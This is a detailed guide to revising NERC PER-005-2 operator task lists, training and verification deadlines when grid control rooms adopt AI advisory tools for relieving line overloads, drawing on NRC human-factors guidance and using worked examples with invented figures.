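1. Split the old task into detecting, diagnosing, choosing, acting and confirming.
2. Mark whether a person or the tool now does each part.
3. For each part the tool has taken over, ask how the operator can know that the tool has run, that it is within its valid range and that it is right, and how the operator can stop it.
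4. Write a task statement for each piece of work this reveals, and one for doing the job without the tool.
5. Rate the new tasks for difficulty, importance and frequency.

Much of this is ordinary task analysis. The U.S. Department of Energy (1994) tells analysts to record the conditions under which a task begins, the standard for doing it acceptably, the critical steps, and the knowledge, skills and abilities it needs. The second and third steps are additions for the tool, and PER-005-2 doesn't require them.

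### Splitting the task and marking who does each part

The sample statement in PER-005-2 begins with a violation of a system operating limit and ends with the loading back within normal limits. In the opening case, the operator does five things between those two points. The operator detects the overload when an alarm shows 1,050 megawatts on a line with a limit of 1,000, and diagnoses that a neighbouring line has failed and half its flow has moved to this one. The operator then chooses to shift 100 megawatts from generator A to generator B, acts by instructing both plants, and confirms that the flow has fallen to 990 megawatts and that no other line is over its limit.

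To mark who does what, a company can use the model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wrote it to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Onnasch and colleagues used the same stages.

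| Part of the work | Stage in the model | Before the tool | With an advisory tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Acquiring information | EMS raises the alarm, operator reads it | No change |
| Diagnosing | Analysing information | Operator, using the EMS | Operator finds the cause; tool estimates each generator's effect |
| Choosing | Selecting a decision | Operator | Tool proposes, operator decides |
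| Acting | Implementing the action | Operator | No change |
| Confirming | Acquiring and analysing information again | Operator | No change |

The model has no separate stage for confirming, but the analysis should list it separately. The PNNL engineer who skipped one of the actions he had studied left equipment outside its limits, and a careful check of the result would have caught that.

The second row is easy to overlook because a vendor will probably describe the tool as one that chooses remedies. To choose them, the tool must estimate how much each generator affects the line, perhaps in a way that nobody can inspect. If that estimate is wrong, the recommendation can be bad even when the operator's diagnosis is correct.

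Parasuraman and colleagues also give a ten-level scale for decisions, which helps with the third and fourth rows. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, as TenneT's GridOptions does, and the operator has to compare them. At level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion once a person approves. A company should check whether the "accept" button also sends the instructions to the power plants. If it does, the tool has taken over acting as well as choosing, and the operator has to know whether the instructions arrived and how to cancel them.

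### Four questions about each part the tool has taken over

The operator first needs to know whether the tool has run since the grid last changed. Suppose it recalculates every five minutes, last ran at 14:05, and the neighbouring line failed at 14:07. The recommendation on the screen at 14:08 was calculated for a grid that still had that line. The operator has to compare the time of the tool's data with the time of the latest event. The clock on the display and a green light showing that the software is running don't show whether the recommendation is current. FirstEnergy's computer staff relied on that kind of evidence in 2003 when they thought they had fixed the alarms.

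A tool's valid range is the set of conditions in which its developers have evidence that it works. It might cover demand between 6,000 and 11,000 megawatts, with no more than two lines out of service, on the network as it stood in March. An operator can check the first two conditions in the EMS in a few seconds. The third is harder to check because somebody has to remember that a new line opened in June. Support staff could mark the tool as out of range on the day the network changes, so operators don't have to remember the changes themselves.

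If a vendor cannot say what a tool's valid range is, training will not enable operators to recognise when the tool has left it. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that poor performance can come from faulty equipment or inadequate procedures, and tells companies to confirm that training is the right solution before they develop any. A company with such a tool needs better documentation from the vendor, or a rule that operators check every recommendation, even when conditions seem ordinary.

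To check whether a recommendation is right, the operator needs a source that doesn't share the tool's mistake. A power-flow study is independent of the tool's learned estimates, so it would show that the new line has cut the relief from 60 megawatts to 45. But the study and the tool may start from the same state estimate. If that estimate has the wrong position for a switch, both will give the same wrong result. To catch this kind of error, the operator needs a meter reading, a telephone call to the neighbouring control room, or somebody at the substation.

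A check can also lose its independence later without anyone intending it. Choi and colleagues suggest that generative AI could improve state estimation where measurements are missing. If a company adopted this idea, one learned model would fill in data for the study used to check another. The two models might fail for unrelated reasons, but the company would need to establish that. It should also record in the task analysis what each check depends on.

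An operator who ignores a bad recommendation from an advisory tool leaves the tool running for colleagues and the next shift. To withdraw it properly, the operator needs the authority to take it out of service, a way to tell everyone who uses it, and a rule about who may return it to service.

The operator must also deal with whatever an automated tool leaves unfinished. If the tool stops after lowering plant A by 100 megawatts and raising plant B by only 40, the area is 60 megawatts short of generation. The operator has to finish the shift or reverse it, and needs to know which instructions the plants have already received.

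### The nuclear regulator's version

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed guidance on the same problem. Its staff use NUREG-0711 to review how the designers of a nuclear plant have provided for the people who will run it. Revision 3 dates from 2012 and is still in use. The NRC's January 2026 guidance on control-room displays and controls (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) refers reviewers to it for the detailed procedures.

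NRC is much more explicit than NERC about supervision. It expects designers who divide work between people and automation to consider people's responsibility to monitor automatic functions, detect failures and deterioration, and take over by hand when necessary. The task analysis should then cover these duties, including monitoring automated systems that are important to safety and carrying out the backup response when automation fails or degrades. It should also cover the use of automated aids such as computer-based procedures. An advisory tool for overloads is such an aid, and NERC's abandoned 2007 list included little about supervising tools that only advise.

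For each major plant function, such as removing heat from the reactor, the designers must identify the readings that show whether the function is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose, and ready to be ended. These five questions resemble the four about a tool, but NRC has no close equivalent to the valid range. When a cooling system works, the operator can see the water level in the reactor vessel return to normal. But a tool that recommends remedies can be available and operating while its advice is wrong, and nothing on the grid shows the error until somebody acts on the advice.

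The two regulators also use task analysis for different purposes. Designers of a nuclear plant use it to decide what alarms, displays and controls people need, how many staff to have and how to train them. PER-005-2 connects the task list only to training. If a grid company discovers that its operators can't see how old the tool's data is, the standard doesn't require it to ask for a better display, although it would be foolish to train people to work around the problem when the vendor could fix it.

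The NRC advises designers who are modifying existing plants to look for the notes and memory aids that operators have made for themselves, since these suggest that the old displays didn't fully meet their needs. Grid companies can easily do the same. For example, a grid operator may have a handwritten card showing which generators relieve which lines. Nobody will update the card after the tool arrives, but operators will need it when the tool fails. The company should put that information into the fallback procedure while the people who wrote the card still work there.

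### The list before and after the tool

The company in this example starts with one task-list entry for overloads, the sample statement in PER-005-2. Once an advisory tool is in service, the company could replace that entry with six. The times are invented for a line that can safely carry 1,050 megawatts for 20 minutes.

| Task | Condition | Action | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the tool | The tool is in service | Compare the time of its data with the latest network event, and present conditions with its valid range | At the start of each shift and before using any recommendation |
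| Check a recommendation | The tool has recommended a remedy for a violation | Run the remedy through a power-flow study | Correctly state the resulting flow and any new violation within 4 minutes of the alarm |
| Accept or reject it | The check is complete, or the time for it has run out | Decide, and carry out the remedy if accepted | Within 5 minutes of the alarm; reject any remedy that leaves or creates a violation, and any that is still unchecked |
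| Withdraw the tool | It is wrong, out of date or outside its valid range | Take it out of service and tell everyone who uses it | Before the operator closes the event in the log |
| Relieve the overload without the tool | There is a violation and no usable recommendation | Carry out the correct procedure | Loading within normal limits within 20 minutes of the alarm |
| Report the error | The operator has rejected a recommendation or suspects a fault | Record the recommendation, the time of its data, the result of the check and the action taken instead | Before the end of the shift, in enough detail for support staff to reproduce the case |

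The fifth entry is the original task with a new condition. It includes all five parts of the original task, so an operator who can do it can also carry out and confirm a remedy suggested by the tool. The company therefore doesn't need a separate entry for acting on the tool's good advice.

The standards for monitoring, withdrawing and reporting have few numbers, but an assessor can still observe whether the operator meets them. According to NERC's guidance, a clear standard also lets operators know when they have completed a task. This is particularly useful for monitoring, where an operator could otherwise watch the screen all day without knowing whether that was enough.

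Operators will sometimes want to amend a recommendation. With the new line in service, shifting 100 megawatts from A to B brings the overloaded line down only to 1,005, but shifting 120 would bring it to 1,050 − 120 × 0.45 = 996. An operator who spots this has quickly found a good remedy, but it is now the operator's own, and the study of the original recommendation doesn't show whether the extra 20 megawatts will overload something else. The company should treat an amended recommendation as a rejected one and require a new study.

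### Where the time limit comes from

A deadline for accepting or rejecting a recommendation is useful only if it leaves the operator enough time to carry out another remedy after a rejection. The company can find the deadline by working backwards from the 20 minutes. Suppose that after a rejection the operator needs 6 minutes to find and study another remedy, 2 to instruct the plants and 1 to confirm the result. Generator B can raise its output by 20 megawatts a minute, so a 100-megawatt shift takes another 5 minutes. The total is 14 minutes, which leaves 6 minutes for everything before the rejection.

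The NRC similarly compares the time available with the time required for important human actions. The time available comes from an analysis of plant behavior, and the time required comes from a documented sequence of operator actions. Designers then add a margin and explain why it is large enough. With a one-minute margin, the grid operator has to decide within five minutes of the alarm: one minute to read the alarm and the recommendation, three for the study and one to decide.

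The time estimates for each step matter a lot. If the study took five minutes instead of three, the operator couldn't finish it before the deadline, and the company would need a faster check. A table of up-to-date distribution factors might do, since multiplying 100 by 0.45 takes seconds, but it would show the effect only on the lines it covers. The NRC wants designers to use techniques that reduce bias when their estimates depend on expert judgment. Operators asked how long they take to find a remedy may well recall their faster times, so the company should time them in a simulator.

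By the same figures, an operator who works by hand from the start needs 15 minutes, including one to read the alarm. An operator who checks and accepts a good recommendation needs 13, and one who rejects a bad recommendation and starts again needs 19. A good recommendation saves two minutes and a bad one adds four. Skipping the study would save five minutes on a good recommendation, which is a strong temptation when most recommendations are good.

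### What operators would meet on shift

The next step is to rate the tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company has 120 overloads a year, divided equally among 20 operators. Before the tool arrives, each operator relieves 120 ÷ 20 = 6 overloads a year. After it arrives, the tool is unavailable for 5 percent of overloads and wrong for another 2 percent. Even if operators catch every wrong recommendation, they relieve only 120 × 0.07 = 8.4 overloads a year by hand, or 0.42 per operator.

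| | Cases per operator per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relieving an overload by hand, before the tool | 6 | 2 months |
| Relieving an overload by hand, with the tool | 0.42 | 2.4 years |
| Receiving any recommendation | 5.7 | 2 months |
| Receiving a wrong recommendation | 0.12 | 8.3 years |

Suppose the company rates how often a task occurs on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means three to eleven times a year and 1 means less than once a year. It treats a rating of 3 or more as frequent. The rating for relieving an overload by hand drops from 3 to 1. The task is still difficult and important, so the usual decision tree now prescribes regular refreshers as well as initial training. The U.S. Department of Energy calls this category "overtrain".

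Operators check recommendations more often, nearly six times a year, but nearly all of those checks confirm good advice. The task is difficult when the advice is wrong and the operator has to notice, which happens about once every eight years. The company should base the frequency rating on these cases, because they are the ones for which it needs the skill. If it counted every check, the task would be rated 3 and, under the tree, operators would get initial training without refreshers.

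Surveying operators is a poor way to collect these ratings. If wrong recommendations arrive at random, about 11 of the 20 operators will have encountered none after five years, so they can't say how hard it is to recognise one. The company would do better to take the frequency from the tool's log and the difficulty from simulator results. However, the log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. An error that everyone accepted will look like a success, so support staff would have to rerun a sample of past recommendations to estimate the true rate.

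### Why experience on shift cannot teach the task

Under the department's method, companies can leave some tasks for people to learn on the job. That won't work here. The number of wrong recommendations each operator meets in a year is:

overloads × share with a wrong recommendation ÷ operators

A more accurate tool therefore gives operators less practice in dealing with wrong recommendations. If the vendor halves the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, each operator sees a wrong recommendation about once every 17 years. Even at 2 percent, an operator who stays in the job for ten years has about a 30 percent chance of never seeing one.

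Operators learn the wrong lesson from the practice they do get, because they see about 46 good recommendations for every wrong one, and each good one makes the study seem unnecessary. They may not learn much from the rare wrong one either. If an operator accepts the shift and the line stays at 1,005 megawatts, the alarm remains and the mistake is obvious. But if a remedy brings the line to 995 while leaving another line vulnerable to the next failure, it looks like a success, and the operator learns nothing unless somebody reviews it afterwards.

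These conclusions depend on the invented figures, so a company should substitute its own. With 3,000 overloads a year and the same 20 operators, each operator would encounter three wrong recommendations a year and might learn partly from experience, although that many overloads would be a more urgent problem than the task list.

A simulator can supply the missing cases. If each operator has two sessions a year with ten overloads each, and the instructor makes two recommendations per session wrong, the operator sees four wrong recommendations a year instead of 0.12. At two hours a session, this takes 80 operator-hours a year for the whole company. The instructor should include errors that the tool could plausibly make, such as overestimating B's effect after a network change, because operators will easily spot obvious ones, such as a proposal to black out a city.

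Another possibility is to have operators relieve some real overloads by hand while the tool is working. NRC supports the general idea, advising that people be given a function when they need to stay involved to keep track of the situation in case they have to take over. If operators in this example handled one in five overloads without looking at the tool's advice, their manual cases would rise from 0.42 to about 1.5 a year. But they would receive fewer recommendations, so each would meet a wrong one only about once in ten years. They could avoid this by looking at the recommendation after choosing their own remedy and investigating any large difference. That should be safe for mild overloads with plenty of time to act, but too risky for severe ones.

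Assessors need to include good recommendations as well as bad ones in the test. If every recommendation is wrong, an operator who rejects everything gets full marks. Including several of each also makes it harder to pass by guessing. An operator who tosses a coin has a 1 in 4 chance of getting everything right with one good and one bad recommendation, and a 1 in 64 chance with three of each.

### When the tool stops without warning

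In its 2024 white paper on AI, NERC asked whether operators could keep the grid reliable if a tool failed suddenly. A company can turn that question into a test of its fifth task. Because the failure is sudden, it matters when in the 20 minutes the tool stops.

If the tool is already out of service when the overload begins, the operator needs 15 minutes and has 5 to spare. If it fails after the operator has spent five minutes reading and checking its advice, but before the recommendation can be used, the operator has 15 minutes left for 14 minutes of work. That work may take longer than 14 minutes, because in the experiments people who had been relying on automation tended to do worse when they had to take over.

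The assessor should therefore switch the tool off partway through an overload as well as before one starts. The condition in the task statement, "no usable recommendation", covers both situations, but a trainer in a hurry will choose the easier one, switching the tool off beforehand, unless the company writes the harder one into the test.

If an operator fails this test, the company can train the operator, set an earlier deadline for giving up on the tool, or keep the line's normal loading lower so that an overload takes longer to become dangerous. Lower loading costs money every day because generators that are cheap to run have to produce less. It may still be worth it while the tool is new and nobody knows how often it stops.

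The white paper also recommends topics for training operators to use AI, but PER-005-2 requires the company to build its training from tasks. A lesson on how neural networks learn doesn't give the company a task it can verify an operator is able to perform, so the company should attach each topic to the task that needs it. For example, knowing that a model can be unreliable on conditions absent from its training data belongs with monitoring the tool, because it explains why the operator compares present conditions with the valid range. If a topic doesn't help with any task on the list, either the topic is unnecessary or a task is missing.

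### When there are too many entries

Six entries for one tool are manageable. But if a company has 60 tasks, brings in tools for six of them, and replaces each of those six tasks with six entries, the list grows to 54 + 36 = 90. Verifying 20 operators on the 30 additional entries takes 600 checks. An assessor will be tempted to sign these off in batches, which would weaken the evidence that operators can do the tasks on the list.

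A long task list also increases the risk of a violation. NERC grades verification failures by the share of operators whom the company has verified on all their assigned tasks. If 3 of a company's 20 operators each lack a single check, the share is 85 percent and the violation is graded "high" severity. The grade is the same whether the missing checks concern restoring the grid after a blackout or filling in an error report. Companies therefore have a reason to keep minor supervisory work off the list, even if listing it would help operators.

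The company can avoid much of this growth. If operators monitor, withdraw and report on all six tools in the same way, one entry for each of those activities covers all the tools. Checking a recommendation and deciding on it always happen together, so they can be one entry for each tool. Each tool also needs an entry for the fallback. With three shared entries and two for each tool, the list comes to 54 + 3 + 12 = 69, and the nine additional entries take 180 checks.

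It is reasonable to merge two entries unless an operator could be good at one and bad at the other. An operator who can withdraw the overload tool can probably withdraw a similar tool that recommends voltage settings, if the screens are alike. The same operator may still be unable to withdraw an automated tool that has left generators partway through a change in output, so this task needs its own entry. The company should never merge relieving an overload by hand with judging the tool's remedy, since the experiments give no grounds to assume that people who can do one can do the other.

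A company can merge entries in the task list and still keep separate evidence for each task. One simulator scenario with a wrong recommendation can test an operator on checking, rejecting, withdrawing, relieving the overload by hand and reporting, and the assessor can record each result separately. A second scenario with a good recommendation shows whether the operator will accept one. Getting several checks from each session helps the company more than shortening the list does. The U.S. Department of Energy also groups tasks into "duty areas", each a major part of the job. An operator can find six entries under "relieving overloads" much more easily than six scattered through a list of 90.

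The nuclear regulator has had to limit its own reviews in a similar way. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives its staff interim guidance on fitting the review to the plant. An earlier version, in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describes a process for focusing on the parts of a design that matter most to safety and are likely to make it hard for people to act correctly. A grid company could use the same two criteria to decide which tools deserve detailed entries. A tool that recommends remedies for overloads clearly deserves them, while a demand forecast that operators already compare with actual demand probably needs one entry at most.

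The comparison is limited because NRC is deciding where its reviewers should spend their time, while PER-005-2 requires a list of all real-time reliability-related tasks. A company can use risk to decide how finely to divide the supervisory work and how much training to give, but it can't leave out a task just because its risk is low.

Each supervisory task on the list may be reasonable, but together they may take more time than an operator has. If six tools each need two minutes of monitoring every half hour, the operator spends 12 minutes of every 30 monitoring them. NRC tells designers to consider a person's role as the sum of all the functions assigned to that person, and to make sure that those functions don't interfere with each other. A company that adds up the minutes in its task statements may find that it needs another operator on each shift, one display that monitors all six tools,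 or fewer tools.

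## Keeping the list current when the tool changes

A task list describes operators' work with one version of a tool. The vendor may release several versions a year, and the company may retrain the model on its own data between releases. NERC's training standard requires the company to review the list and evaluate the training programme every calendar year, and to check its operators within six months of a new or modified task.

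### The yearly review and evaluation

NERC's *PER-005-2* requires a yearly review of the list (Requirement R1.1.1). Version 1, *Standard PER-005-1* (2009), stated the purpose more clearly by requiring a yearly update "to identify new or modified tasks for inclusion in training". NERC dropped those words from version 2, but a new tool is still one of the most likely reasons for a list to need updating.

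Yearly reviews can be much more than 12 months apart. NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, from January 2014, instructs auditors to count a calendar year from 1 January to 31 December. A company could therefore review its list on 4 January 2027 and again on 29 December 2028. If it installed a tool on 15 February 2027, the new tasks could stay off the list for more than 22 months. An auditor might object that the list should have been updated in 2027, since the requirement covers updates as well as reviews. The company could avoid this dispute by also reviewing the affected entries whenever a tool changes.

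The yearly evaluation under Requirement R1.4 covers the training, not the task list. NERC accepts instructors' observations, feedback from trainees and supervisors, test results and internal audits as evidence that the evaluation took place. A company with an advisory tool could add simulator results on how operators handle bad recommendations, which show whether the training works.

NERC sets no deadline for the changes that the evaluation calls for, but failing to make them is a violation. If a company writes in December that its operators need practice in rejecting bad recommendations and then does nothing, that written statement is evidence of the violation.

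A company that adds supervisory tasks to its list also has to train operators on them. In paragraph 34 of Order No. 742, FERC found that the continual training in a systematic approach must cover "any new tasks relevant to the operation of the Bulk-Power System" as well as refreshers. FERC was ruling on version 1, but version 2 still requires a systematic approach. FERC set no date for this training, so only verification has a fixed deadline.

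### When the six months begin

Under Requirement R3.1, the company has six months from "a modification or addition" of a task to verify that its operators can perform it. But in the standard's severity table, NERC describes the violation as failing to verify operators within six months of a modification to the task *list*. The two deadlines match only if the company changes the list on the day the work changes.

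| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The overload tool goes live and operators start judging its recommendations |
| 15 August 2027 | Deadline, counting from the change to the task |
| 15 November 2027 | The company adds the new tasks to its list |
| 15 May 2028 | Deadline, counting from the change to the list |

If this company checks its operators in mid-January 2028, it is either four months early or five months late. The difference also matters on shift. At the invented rates used earlier, 20 operators receive 114 recommendations a year, of which 2.4 are wrong. They would have received about 57 recommendations by August 2027, including one wrong one, and about 143 by May 2028, including three wrong ones.

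R3.1 covers tasks "identified in" the list, which supports counting from the date the list changed. There is also a practical reason to do so, because in August 2027 the company had no written task or standard to check anyone against. FERC's description of version 1 adds some support, since it has operators re-verified after "program content is modified", but FERC was summarizing the rule, not deciding which date counts.

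Counting from the task is the stronger reading because it follows the wording of the requirement, while the severity table is only used to grade violations. Counting from the list would also give companies more time if they updated it late. The company that left its new tasks off the list until 29 December 2028 would have until 29 June 2029 to verify its operators, more than 28 months after the tool went live. Until NERC resolves the discrepancy, a company should plan for the August date.

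The company can avoid most of the problem by updating the list before the tool goes live, then training and checking operators in a simulator. An auditor might question whether a check made before the change counts as "within six months of" it. The wording doesn't exclude an earlier check, but a cautious company could also have a supervisor watch each operator use the tool once after it goes live and sign a dated check sheet, which NERC accepts as evidence. If 57 recommendations arrived at random among 20 operators in six months, about one operator would receive none and would need another simulator session.

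The severity levels give companies an odd set of incentives:

| Failure after a tool changes | Severity |
|---|---|
| Not reviewing the list, or not updating it when necessary | Moderate |
| Not evaluating the training programme, or not making the changes identified | Moderate |
| Not basing training materials on the list | High |
| Not delivering training based on the list | Severe |
| Not verifying operators on a new or modified task within six months | High |

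A late check on one operator out of 20 gets the same "high" grade under R3.1 as late checks on all 20. But if the company has checked nobody on a new task assigned to everyone, that would also be a "severe" violation of the general duty to verify, because none of its operators has passed all their assigned tasks and the threshold is 70 percent. Failing to update the list is only a "moderate" violation. If the six months ran from the list update, a company that never updated its list would therefore get a less severe grade than one that updated it and then checked nobody.

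### Which changes modify a task

The standard does not define a modified task. The January 2014 draft worksheet excludes changes, such as "simply rewording for clarification", that don't affect how the operator performs the task or what the operator has to know. NERC's first draft, from October 2013, had the same rule. This suggests that a change to a tool modifies a task if operators must then do or know something different, or meet a different standard.

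The following tests extend that idea to five kinds of change. They are an inference from a draft, and NERC has not adopted them.

| Change to the tool | Test | Is the task modified? |
|---|---|---|
| New screen | Can operators who passed on the old screen still meet the standard on the new one? | Only if some cannot |
| Retraining on new data | Does the new model have a different valid range, or make different kinds of mistakes? | Yes, if either has changed |
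| Wider scope | Does the tool recommend anything that operators haven't shown they can check? | Yes, or there is a new task |
| Move from advice to automatic action | Can the tool now do something to the grid that used to need a person's approval? | Yes |
| Silent vendor update | Have the tool's answers to a fixed set of cases changed? | Depends on which of the other changes the update contains |

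The five-minute deadline in the earlier example left one minute for reading the recommendation. Suppose a new screen moves the timestamp on the tool's data to a separate menu, so reading takes two minutes. The operator then needs six minutes and misses the deadline. A few operators could discover this in a simulator before the release. The company may then prefer to have the vendor put the timestamp back on the main screen, which is probably cheaper than retraining 20 people.

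**Retraining on new data**

Retraining is the hardest case because the wording of the task statement may stay the same. Suppose the vendor retrains the overload tool after the new line opens, and support staff run both versions on the same 500 past and simulated overloads. The old version gives 10 bad remedies, most of them because it overestimates generator B's effect. The new version gives five, but all five rely on generators already near their maximum output.

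The tool has improved, but the operators' task has changed. They had learned to distrust remedies that relied on B, and now they have to check how much more each generator can produce. If the five bad remedies had been among the original 10 and had the same cause, operators would not need to know anything new. The company could record the result and leave the task unchanged.

Treating every retraining as a modification would be simpler, but if the company retrains the model monthly, checking 20 operators on one entry each time takes 240 checks a year. If the company never treats retraining as a modification, it could miss small changes that add up. Each of 12 monthly versions could look almost the same as the one before, while the twelfth differs a great deal from the first. Support staff should therefore compare each new version with the one on which the company last verified its operators.

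**Wider scope.** Suppose a tool that recommended only shifts between generators now also recommends switching lines out of service. Switching a line changes the factors an operator would use to quickly check a shift from generator A to generator B, so the operator needs a full power-flow study and has to know why the quick check no longer works.

Widening the tool's valid range can be a much smaller change. If the vendor raises the tool's demand limit from 11,000 to 12,000 megawatts, operators who have memorised the old limit need to learn the new one, but those whose screen shows the limit beside current demand can work as before. The company has less to re-verify if it puts such numbers on the screen or in a reference document instead of in the task statement.

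**Move from advice to automatic action**

A company might let the tool carry out shifts below 50 megawatts by itself but still require approval for larger ones. Operators then have to notice small mistakes after the tool has made them, stop the tool, and finish or reverse an incomplete shift. None of that was in their original task of judging recommendations. The company may only need to change one software setting to do this, so the people who track new installations could easily miss it.

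*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes several ways a tool can change without going through a utility's change process. A vendor may turn on a feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier. An employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. A model update may change the recommendation an operator sees.

If the six months run from the date the task changes, they may start before the company knows about the change. Suppose a vendor updates the model on 1 March and this changes a task. A company that finds out on 1 July has two months left, and one that finds out in October has already missed the deadline. Running a fixed set of test cases every week would usually reveal a large change within days, although it would miss changes that don't affect those cases. A contract that lets the company delay each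 update until it has been tested would be better protection.

### Whether the cybersecurity rule would catch a model update

Trainers might expect to hear about updates through CIP-010, NERC's cybersecurity standard on changes to the configuration of computer systems, but industry advisers disagree about how much it covers. HSI, a training vendor, tells utilities in *AI in the Control Room* that AI models evolve and that each change must be documented, tested and reviewed. Ampyx Cyber warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves without altering the CIP-010 baseline, the recorded configuration against which a company checks its systems.

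The next version of the standard fits the warning better. FERC approved 11 modified cybersecurity standards on 19 March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) counts the changes to CIP-010 among the most significant for companies' operations.

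Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a company must authorise changes that alter the behaviour of its cyber security controls, such as restrictions on network access or the way users log in. NERC lists software updates among the changes that may do this, so a vendor's new version of the whole program would probably get a change record. A new model inside the same program might recommend different generators without affecting any security control, and the company would then have no duty to authorise it under this requirement.

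The required tests have the same limit. For the systems that matter most to the grid, the company must test a change before using it, but only to check that the security controls still work. A model that overestimates generator B's effect could pass. The company must also check these systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, again with a focus on security controls. NERC also accepts a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically, so it is possible that nobody reads about each update.

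HSI's advice is therefore good practice, but it goes further than the wording of CIP-010-5. Ampyx Cyber points out that some AI tools will fall outside the cybersecurity standards even though they affect operations. Even when a change is recorded, CIP-010-5 doesn't require anyone to send the record to the training department.

A company can close most of this gap by adding one question to its change form about whether the change could affect what operators see, do or need to know. If the answer is yes or unclear, the trainers get a copy. The form should cover changes to models, prompts, data sources, connections to other software, permissions and vendor features, all of which Ampyx Cyber lists as possible causes of different behaviour. The company also needs an inventory of its tools that lists each tool's owner and the task-list entries it affects, so that staff know which tasks to review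 when a vendor announces an update.

### What auditors examine

The two draft worksheets describe an audit in some detail, but NERC may have changed the procedure in its final version, so a company preparing for an audit should ask its regional body for the current worksheet. NERC also warns in the drafts that the worksheet is only a reference and that auditors must rely on the standard itself.

According to the January 2014 draft, auditors examine the company's documented method and confirm that the company used it to create the list. They look for a memo, meeting minutes or a dated list that shows each year's review. They read a sample of training materials to see whether these support the tasks on the list. Then they choose operators from an organisation chart and look for their names in the attendance logs.

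For the six-month rule, the company must state whether it has added or modified any tasks, and when. It supplies its previous list and a list of the changes. The auditor then selects some of the new or modified tasks and examines the dated checks on individual operators. A company that overwrites its list at every review will have trouble supplying the previous one, so it should save each version.

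Auditors don't have to rely entirely on what the company tells them, because NERC allows them to identify added tasks from their own knowledge of the company's history and operations. If a company announced its new tool in a press release in February, an auditor can ask why the list didn't change until November. The draft also has companies report when they added or modified a task, not when they revised the list, which modestly supports counting the six months from the change to the task.

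How much an auditor checks depends on the risk to the grid. The auditor may leave a requirement out of the audit or review every operator's training records. A company that has passed an audit therefore can't assume that the auditor approved of how it handled its tools, because the auditor may not have examined the task list.

Penalties would be better evidence than a draft worksheet of how regional bodies interpret these rules. NERC publishes its enforcement actions, and a company should search them for PER-005 cases before it relies on the later deadline or removes a disputed task from its list.

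### A record for removing an automated task

R3.1 applies when a company adds or modifies a task, but not when it removes one. If a company with 20 operators replaces its overload entry with six new ones and assigns all six to everyone, it has to make 120 checks within six months. If it deletes the entry without replacing it, it doesn't have to make any. An auditor therefore has good reason to look closely at a deletion, so the company needs a record of the decision that someone who took no part in it can follow.

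Consider a company that wants to stop listing the manual calculation of the cheapest mix of generation, because its economic dispatch program has done that work for years. A convincing record might contain the following:

- The old task statement, the date of removal and the name of the manager who approved it.
- The name and version of the program that does the calculation.
- What operators do when the program fails. Here they keep generation and demand in balance without overloading any line, and accept a higher cost until the program returns.
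- The number of the fallback entry for that work, with the dates on which each assigned operator passed the check.
- Evidence that operators don't need the old task. For example, the program failed four times in three years, and the logs show that operators used the fallback each time.
- The changes that would make the company reconsider, such as a new dispatch program or a revised emergency plan.

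The logs are the most persuasive evidence because they show what operators did when the program was unavailable. If the program has never failed, the company can switch it off in a simulator and see whether any operators need the old calculation.

The company should keep this record for as long as the task stays off the list, even if that is longer than NERC's usual retention period, since an auditor could ask about a removal made before the previous audit. It should also keep the old training materials and operators' check records. If the company later withdraws the tool and puts the task back, it will have six months to verify every operator again, but operators will have to do the task from the first day.

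## Training the staff who build and maintain the tool

When a tool recommends how to relieve an overload, engineers who may never enter the control room make some of the judgements that operators used to make. They choose the data the model learns from, set its thresholds and approve its updates.

An engineer might decide how far below its limit a remedy should bring an overloaded line. For a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts and a margin of 10, the tool recommends shifting 100 megawatts from generator A to generator B, to bring the line down to 990. With a margin of 20, it recommends shifting about 117, to reach 980. In the earlier example of a new line missing from the model, the smaller shift leaves the overloaded line at 1,005 megawatts, while the larger one leaves it at about 997. Operators working by hand would choose a margin for each overload, whereas the engineer chooses it once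 for every operator on every shift, perhaps months in advance.

Under PER-005-2, whether support staff must be trained depends on the kind of work they do, not on how much they influence operators' decisions.

### What Requirement R5 asks for

Under Requirement R5, the company must train its operations support personnel on how their jobs affect the real-time tasks on the operators' list. In its petition to FERC, NERC explained that support staff don't have to learn the operators' own responsibilities. For example, an engineer who calculates limits must learn how a wrong limit affects an operator who is relieving an overload, but doesn't have to learn how to relieve the overload.

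The company must keep training records with names and dates, and evaluate the training every calendar year. NERC suggests that the company start from the operators' task list and pick out the tasks that involve the support staff.

The training of support staff therefore depends on which tasks are on the operators' list. If a company removes the overload task because an automated tool now does the work, R5 no longer requires the company to teach the engineer how limits affect that task. But the engineer's limits still determine when the tool acts, and a mistake in them can now change generator output without an operator's approval. If the company instead replaces the overload task with supervisory and fallback tasks, the engineer's training must cover any of those tasks that the engineer's work affects.

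R5 also has no equivalent of the six-month deadline for verifying operators on a changed task, so support staff may have to wait for the next yearly evaluation before anyone updates their training.

One commenter on a draft, in a collection published by NERC (2013), objected that this approach was not really systematic, because a systematic analysis is supposed to find all the tasks in a job and the draft considered only the job's connections to the operators' tasks. The objection applies well to people who maintain learned models. Their work includes noticing when training data no longer resembles the grid and comparing a new version of a model with the old one. Training under R5 could show them why these tasks matter to operators without teaching them how to do the tasks.

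### Three people behind the tools

NERC's definition covers anyone who handles "outage coordination or assessments" for the current or next day, and anyone who sets operating limits or nomograms (charts showing how one limit depends on other conditions). Either kind of work counts only if it is "in direct support of Real-time operations".

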